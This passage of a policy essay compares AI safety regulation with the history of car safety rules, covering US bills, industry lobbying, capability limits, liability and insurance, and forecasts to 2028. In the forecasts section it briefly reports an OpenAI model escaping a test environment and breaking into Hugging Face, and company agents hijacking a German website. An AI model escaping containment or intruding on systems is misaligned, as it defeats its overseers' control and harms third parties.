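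A company that publicly asks for regulation and privately drafts a weak version behaves roughly as Stigler would have predicted. A more charitable reading is that Anthropic wanted a bill that could pass under a president hostile to regulation. The text alone doesn't show which reading is right.

None of the three main proposals is close to becoming law. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, with one Republican among its backers, and most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. Any bill still unfinished when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

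The White House has moved faster. In September 2026 President Trump dismissed calls for regulation as a "SICK conspiracy" against AI. By October his administration had set up a Super Intelligence Force, which commissioned a report on AI risks and began work on incident reporting. It then gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Hashim and colleagues thought that MONITOR's licensing would in effect formalise how the administration already handles new models. If so, much of the oversight of new models now depends on arrangements that the next president could drop without Congress.

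### Money and public opinion

The AI industry mounted the largest early effort to influence AI policy through elections. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections), began in 2025 with more than $100 million. Its funders were the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. The New York Times reported that Meta was preparing to spend $65 million on state politics in 2026.

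These sums are small compared with what is at stake. Anthropic's shares went on sale in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.3 trillion. A $100 million campaign would need to raise that value by less than 0.01% to pay for itself.

But Anthropic has funded the other side, giving $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. By October Leading the Future had reported a quarter with no new donations, and Hashim and Irwin wrote that the safety groups had become a major source of campaign money. In Olson's terms, the public's side would normally struggle to raise anything, but here a producer supplied some of the money. Spending on lobbyists is more modest. Meta reported about $26 million for federal lobbying on all subjects in 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic reported about $3 million each.

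Polls show that the public is worried about AI. In figures that *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) collected that September, 63 percent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI "will destroy humanity", and 60 percent of voters thought AI executives were telling the truth about the dangers.

Polls like these don't show how many people would change their vote over the issue. Both of the bills Newsom vetoed had public support in polls. Wiener's office cited overwhelming support for SB 1047, and an IIHS survey found that 80 percent of drivers would accept a warning at 10 mph over the limit. Neither poll helped much, probably because few people knew about the vetoes and fewer held them against the governor.

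### Producers who ask for limits

OpenAI had always said it wanted federal AI rules, and the main change in its position since its 2024 letter against SB 1047 is that it now calls for them more urgently. In September 2026 it urged members of Congress to "act now to pass foundational AI safety legislation", according to a Punchbowl News report cited by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The heads of the other big AI companies also called for federal legislation that month, but Congress didn't vote on any. Producers were therefore not the only obstacle by then, though they hadn't agreed on what the law should contain.

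On 30 November Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman went further, proposing that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

A limit needs a measure, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Lower perplexity means better prediction. If a model typically gives the word that comes next a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. Calculating perplexity takes little compute, and any company can do it on the same text.

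Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Developers also improve models by reinforcement learning, which rewards models for completing tasks. This can make them much better at hacking or research without making them better at predicting text. A cap on perplexity would not limit this kind of training, so it would push companies towards it.

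Carmakers and NHTSA had a similar dispute over how many test runs a braking system must pass. In the AI dispute, though, both sides say they want a limit but disagree about which measure to use. In February, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause alone because, it said, rivals would race ahead. A shared limit would address that concern only if every leading company joined, including the Chinese ones, and someone could check the figures.

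Brockman's record shows how hard it is to identify a single industry position. In 2025 he helped fund the main campaign against AI regulation, and a little over a year later he signed a proposal for limits on the most capable models.

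## What the record predicts for AI safeguards

Writers on AI policy often compare AI with cars, but they draw different lessons. After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked a group of academics how California should regulate frontier AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites seat belt requirements as an example of regulation that worked. Volvo introduced the modern belt in 1959, the US government required belts in new cars in 1968 despite the industry's opposition, and carmakers went on selling cars. As late as 1984, 65 percent of Americans opposed laws requiring people to wear them.

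This account conflates two disputes, since carmakers resisted fitting belts and drivers resisted wearing them. But it suggests a useful test: whether a safeguard interferes with what people buy the product for. A filter against biological weapons passes easily. A rule requiring a person to approve every step an AI agent takes would fail, because people use agents to avoid doing the steps themselves.

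*Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) cites Volvo as proof that a company can lead on safety without a law, and argues that governments should reward safe AI with tax credits, contracts and prizes. Arbel thinks Congress doesn't want mandates and that nobody has yet built a "three-point seat belt for AI." Both points look weaker than they did in April 2026, since Congress now has three serious bills and the filters against biological weapons work well. But Arbel is right that no comparable safeguard exists for misalignment.

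Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) think AI developers who test a model, add a filter and call the result safe are repeating an error of the car industry, which used to treat each crash as one driver's mistake. Their paper, *Unsafe at any AUC*, takes its title from Ralph Nader's book on car safety (AUC is a common score for a model's accuracy). Accidents usually come from the way parts, people and incentives fit together. For example, Boeing told regulators that a system in its 737 MAX-8 airliner had worked well in a military tanker, but the airliner's version differed in ways that pilots didn't know about, and people died in crashes.

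Anthropic's filters worked, but a wrong setting kept them off for eleven months on some conversations, which supports the objection that a safeguard is only one part of a complicated system. But a seat belt is also only one part of a complicated system, and belts have saved more lives than almost anything else NHTSA has required.

### How AI differs from cars

AI changes much faster than cars do. Rear-seat belt reminders will have taken 21 years from petition to compliance, and an AI safeguard that took as long from today would arrive in late 2047. The speed of change pushes legislators towards broad duties, such as publishing a safety plan, because a detailed test may be out of date before anyone has to pass it. It can also hurry Congress. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a blog post, notes that the FRONTIER Act went from discussion draft to introduced bill in seven weeks. But introducing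 a bill is easier than passing one, and the FRONTIER Act still isn't law.

AI also has very few leading producers, roughly five according to *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026). By Olson's reasoning, a group that small will find it easy to lobby. But a regulator can supervise five companies one by one, as regulators did with the railroads that installed train control. The paper suggests that the government could test the companies' models itself, but warns that a testing requirement can be enforced only as far as the agency has the staff to keep up with new releases.

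In *Regulating AI*, Callander (2025) attributes an industry's political strength to its money, public sympathy for it, and how many voters are tied to it and where they live. AI developers have money, but they employ far fewer people than carmakers and the public distrusts them. This may be why $100 million bought the industry's super PAC less than people expected.

Most car safety devices protect the buyer first, while safeguards against weapons or hacking mainly protect strangers. Bommasani and colleagues noted that people can reduce their own risk by buckling up but can't opt out of AI's effects on society. Because the benefit goes mainly to strangers, voluntary adoption is less likely, as it was with braking for pedestrians. The objection that people may take risks with their own lives also no longer applies, although Cincinnati voters rejected a speed governor that would have protected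 strangers too.

A car mandate reaches about one vehicle in twenty each year, but an AI developer can add a filter to its service for every user overnight. A rule requiring AI safeguards therefore takes effect sooner, and its mistakes are easier to fix. In 1974 a faulty interlock meant a trip to the garage, while a developer that gets complaints can adjust a filter for everyone the same day. Developers also have a weaker case for the long lead times that carmakers justify by their production plans. Open-weight models are the exception, because nobody can update the copies people have already downloaded.

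Rivalry between countries discourages restraint. A car safety rule puts domestic carmakers at little disadvantage at home, because imports have to comply too. *Regulating AI Development* (Koonin, 2026) argues that limits on AI development are different, because inspectors can't tell a data centre that is training a dangerous model from one that is forecasting the weather. A country that holds back also gives up military power, and restraint hurts people such as doctors and farmers. Koonin accepts that governments can regulate how people use AI within their borders, so the argument is strong against pauses and caps but much weaker against filters, audits or protections for children. The paper also goes too far in suggesting that a credit card and a cloud account are enough to build a dangerous system, since the most capable models cost far more to train.

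The last difference is that the first AI disaster might be too large to learn from. Congress required train control after a crash that killed 25 people, a loss the country could absorb and act on. Smaller warnings don't always lead to action. In 1988 a student's program spread to between 5 and 10 percent of the computers on the internet within a day. A court convicted the student, but the security weaknesses remained, and according to Bommasani and colleagues they had become very hard to remove by 2002.

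The usual cost-benefit test also fails for rare catastrophes. NHTSA values each prevented death at $14.1 million, so a catastrophe that killed a million people would be a loss of $14.1 trillion. A safeguard that cut the yearly chance of such an event by one in 10,000 would be worth $1.4 billion a year, and one that cut it by one in a million would be worth $14 million. Nobody can measure which figure is right, so opponents can always say the benefits are unproven, and supporters can always say that waiting for proof is reckless.

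### What each explanation predicts

The table applies the five explanations for delay to AI safeguards. "Early" means likely to become law in much of the United States by the end of 2028, and "late" means after that.

| Safeguard | Producers block | Users refuse | Rulemaking stalls | Not ready | Voluntary adoption | Overall forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing safety plans, reporting incidents | Early: cheap | Early: unseen | Early: needs no test | Early | Early: leaders already do it | Early |
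| Outside testing and audits | Weakened: firms pick the auditor | Early: unseen | Late: auditors need standards | Early to test, late to pass | Weakened: access stays limited | Early, weakened |
| Protections for minors | Weakened: costs customers | Early: binds few voters | Early: families can sue | Late: little evidence | Early: big firms have begun | Early |
| Cutting off flagged users | Early: few customers lost | Early: binds few | Late: who decides? | Late: error rates unknown | Early: firms can already do it | Early, weakened |
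| Weapons filters | Early: cheap | Early: few refusals | Late: needs a test | Early for biology | Not at all: leaders have them | Late |
| Removing dangerous training data | Not at all: open developers object | No objection | Late | Late: unproven at scale | Weakened | Late or not at all |
| Limits on AI agents | Weakened | Not at all if they interrupt everyone | Late | Late: failure rates unknown | Not at all: customers demand them | Weakened |
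| Marking AI-made material | Early for images, not text | Same | Late: needs a shared standard | Early for images | Weakened: platforms hide the marks | Early for images |
| Passing a misalignment test before release | Not at all | No objection until a popular model is late | Late | Not at all yet | Not at all: rivals race ahead | Not by 2028 without a disaster |

The explanations' predictions differ most for weapons filters, so these filters are the best case for comparing them. If producers or users are the main obstacle to mandates, the law should require filters quickly, because they are cheap and proven and hardly anyone notices them. If no law requires them by 2028, the likely reason is that nobody has written an acceptable test for them, or that legislators think the companies have already dealt with the problem.

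### The main forecasts

Legislators will probably keep requiring disclosure before they impose restraints. Frontier AI laws increasingly share a requirement to publish safety plans, according to CSIS, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defended transparency as the right start for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The history of car safety gives this prediction mixed support. NHTSA published rollover ratings six years before it required stability control, but it required seat belts without a disclosure stage.

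Disclosure could become a permanent substitute for mandated safeguards. Bommasani and colleagues recounted how cigarette companies in the 1960s lobbied for a one-line warning on each pack instead of something stronger. The weak federal rule then blocked stricter state rules.

Safeguards for children will probably come before safeguards against rare catastrophes. The victims are identifiable, the rules restrict few voters, and seven families sued AI developers in November 2025 alone, according to AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026). This forecast is less certain than it was a year ago, however. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a remarkable shift in Washington after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual hacking abilities, in April.

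In July an OpenAI model escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. *The Framework Podcast 07.28.2026* (2026) reported that members of Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act within days. Near misses may therefore prompt some of the political action that disasters prompted for trains, but only if outsiders hear about them. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) cited a Reuters report that OpenAI officials had known for weeks, without disclosing it, that the company's agents had hijacked a German website in May.

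Laws will probably restrict users a company has flagged as dangerous before restricting everyone, much as states put alcohol interlocks and speed limiters in offenders' cars. The parallel is imperfect because a court convicts a drunk driver, while software would flag an AI user. Suppose a service has 100 million users, 1,000 of them are planning something terrible, and the software correctly classifies 99.9 percent of each group. It would flag about 999 dangerous users and about 100,000 innocent ones. People who lose access without a hearing would have a much stronger complaint than convicted speeders.

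Laws to protect children could also upset this forecast by inconveniencing all users. A company that must treat minors differently has to find out who is a minor, and the simplest way is to make every adult prove their age. Some of the bills that a House subcommittee advanced in December 2025 would require age verification, Tech Policy Press reported.

AI safeguard requirements will mostly settle near what the leading companies already do. NHTSA has worked that way since about 2000. The main exception, the 2024 braking rule, required more than carmakers were doing and led to a lawsuit and a proposed delay. The state frontier AI laws also stay close to existing practice, since the big developers were already publishing safety plans. By this reasoning, even the MONITOR Act's licensing is more likely than it sounds, because Hashim and colleagues likened it to current White House practice. But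 Koonin noted that the president's June 2026 order forbids anyone to read it as authorising mandatory licensing.

Deadlines for AI safeguards will slip. Train control and seat-belt reminders got extensions, NHTSA has proposed one for automatic braking, and the EU has already postponed its rules for high-risk AI. AI developers don't need to retool factories, but they do depend on others for standards and qualified auditors.

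A badly designed early rule could provoke a lasting ban on such mandates, as the seat-belt interlock did in 1974, but this is the least likely of the forecasts. The required safeguard would have to interrupt ordinary people many times a day, malfunction often, and become mandatory before developers had fixed its faults. Universal age checks could meet these conditions, as could a hacking filter that kept refusing to help programmers. Developers could fix either one much faster than carmakers could fix an interlock.

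A lasting barrier to AI safeguards could more easily come from a weak rule that nobody hates than from public anger. Bullock called the June 2026 draft by Obernolte and Trahan the best federal proposal so far, but judged that its three-year block on state laws made it harmful overall. Hashim feared that Anthropic's leaked draft would prevent stronger regulation later.

### Whether the largest companies would capture the rules

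Some critics expect AI rules to come too easily because big developers will want them. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, drew on the economist Bruce Yandle's story of bootleggers and Baptists, who both supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales. The Baptists did so from conviction, and the bootleggers because the bans brought them customers. In AI, the safety campaigners are the Baptists and the big developers are the bootleggers. The lead in AI has passed between five or six companies, with about ten more close behind, and prices have fallen by roughly 80 percent since 2023, so the biggest firms have reason to want rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

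The car record contains such cases, including the large trucking companies that asked for speed limiters. In AI, the evidence so far suggests that regulatory capture is more likely to produce a weak rule than a heavy one. OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed SB 1047, and the state laws spare developers with less than $500 million in revenue. Anthropic's draft bill was lenient to everyone, including Anthropic, and *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) reported that it put the company on the defensive.

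Callander described regulation as a race between policymakers, who need time to learn what a new technology does, and the industry, which gains political power while they wait. Callander's remedies include giving authority early to an agency created for AI, and keeping the companies with the most money separate from those with the most jobs. NHTSA's history shows the limits of the first remedy. Congress created a dedicated safety agency in the 1960s, and within about a decade it had retreated from ambitious standards.

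R Street preferred private governance, in which insurers, rating firms and industry bodies compete to set standards. It cited credit-rating agencies as a model, but companies selling mortgage securities paid those agencies for ratings, and many securities rated safe collapsed in 2008. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* found the same conflict of interest in current plans to certify AI. Connecticut's pilot programme will approve up to five certifying bodies, but developers would typically choose and pay the one that judges them. The White House's order that developers hire outside auditors carries the same risk. IIHS avoids the problem because insurers pay for its car ratings.

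### Whether a weak rule can lower safety

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows mathematically how a low minimum standard can reduce safety, even though it doesn't require anyone to do worse than before. In the paper's model, a developer builds a general-purpose AI and a specialist adapts it, for instance for hospitals. Each can pay to make the product safer or better at its job. Customers pay more for safer and better products, and the companies share the revenue. The cost of adding safety rises with the square of the amount a company adds. The developer invests first, and the specialist can only add to what it receives.

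In the paper's simplest example, the companies split revenue equally and each unit of safety brings in one unit of money. A company that adds x units of safety gains 0.5x and pays x², so it does best by adding 0.25. The finished product therefore has a safety of 0.5, and each company makes 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.25² = 0.1875 from safety.

Now suppose the law requires the specialist to sell a product with a safety of at least 0.4. The developer can add no safety, because the specialist must then supply all 0.4 to sell at all. The developer earns 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, which is more than 0.1875. The specialist pays 0.16 to earn 0.2 and stays in business. The rule has lowered safety from 0.5 to 0.4, and any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 would also lower it.

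A stricter minimum of 0.6 raises safety to 0.6. Rules for both companies work better. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the finished product must reach 1, safety doubles and each company earns 0.25, more than with no rule, because neither can leave the work to the other. In the model, a rule on the developer alone never lowers safety.

The result depends on the strong assumptions that safety is a single number the regulator can see, that there is one developer and one specialist with no competitors, and that the specialist can't make the product less safe. In practice, adapting a model can remove its protections. Most importantly, the result depends on customers paying for safety. If they don't, nobody adds any without a rule, so a weak rule can't reduce it.

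The model therefore fits hospital software, whose buyers care whether it harms patients, better than it fits a chatbot that might help a terrorist. The model is an argument against weak rules that cover only the uses of AI. Governments that agree with Koonin that regulating uses is the workable approach would need to make those rules strict or add duties for developers. The state frontier laws apply to developers, so they avoid this problem.

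### Whether liability and insurance could do the work

Courts could make AI companies pay for the harm they cause, and insurers could then charge careless companies more. In *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) doubt this would work, citing the history of insurance against hacking. A 2002 California law made companies disclose data thefts, victims sued, and insurers began covering the costs. By 2012 the US government hoped that insurers would spread good security by rewarding it with lower premiums.

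Most insurers instead set prices by a company's revenue and industry. They sent customers long questionnaires, which could show that a company encrypted its data but not whether it did so properly. In 2022 Congress passed a law to have the government collect incident reports. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI to be harder to price, because there is less data and it goes out of date faster, so they want reporting, testing and audits required in advance.

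Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credited insurers' nervousness about hacking with helping to make logins that require a second proof of identity an industry standard. A reply to Schwarcz and Wolff published by the Institute for Law & AI pointed to several start-ups competing to help insurers price AI risk, and disclosed that its author works for one of them.

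CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* reported an assessment that generative AI fails three of the nine tests insurers use to decide whether a risk is insurable, and that five more are under strain. The worst problem is that insurers currently can't check which models a customer runs or whether its controls exist. Required disclosure and audits would help with that, so insurance needs some regulation in place before it can substitute for other regulation.

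Car insurers used what they learned from millions of crashes to rate cars and to sue the government over air bags. Liability should therefore work best for AI harms that happen often, such as those to young chatbot users, and worst for catastrophes. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* argued that the law should treat frontier AI like blasting with dynamite, so that a developer pays for harm even if it was careful, but conceded that a disaster killing a million people would bankrupt any developer. At NHTSA's dollar figure per death, the damage would be about eleven times Anthropic's $1.3 trillion valuation, so even the threat of losing everything would be too weak a deterrent.

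AI Frontiers proposed catastrophe bonds for part of that gap. Investors in these bonds earn high interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens, so they have reason to examine safety before investing. Legislators have meanwhile moved away from liability. In an interview quoted by the Institute for Law & AI, Wiener described SB 1047 as a liability bill and SB 53 as a transparency bill. Tech Policy Press noted that the EU has withdrawn its proposed AI liability law.

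### Events that would test the forecasts by the end of 2028

The odds below are rough judgements, not the result of a calculation.

| Forecast | Odds | What would confirm it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure before restraint | 70% | On 31 December 2028, no US law in force makes frontier developers run a named safeguard or get approval before release | Such a law is in force by then |
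| Children before catastrophes | 65%, if Congress passes either kind of law | Congress passes a law on chatbots and minors first | Congress first passes binding safety rules for frontier models |
| Flagged users before everyone | 55% | A US law makes companies restrict flagged users, and none makes all adults prove their age or identity to use a general chatbot | A law requiring every adult to do so takes effect |
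| Rules near current practice | 80% | Most large developers already met each new US requirement when it passed | A law demands something that none of them was doing |
| Deadlines slip | 80% | Officials postpone the EU's high-risk rules again (due December 2027 and August 2028) or Illinois's audits (due 2028), or extend the White House's auditor deadline of 31 December 2026 | All four dates hold |
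| A bad rule provokes a lasting ban | 10% | After a public revolt against a rule, Congress forbids agencies or states to require that safeguard, with no end date | No such ban passes, or Congress repairs the rule instead |

If Congress passes no AI law by the end of 2028, the forecast about children stays undecided. A law could also pass by then but take effect too late for the first test. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures, for example, would start 18 months after enactment, so Congress would have to pass it by the middle of 2027.

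In the same period, the extra time Congress allowed for an alcohol detection standard runs out in November 2027, and carmakers must fit the new seat-belt reminders by September 2028. If NHTSA issues the alcohol standard on time, the view that the public will not accept safeguards that restrain everyone will look weaker for AI as well as for cars.
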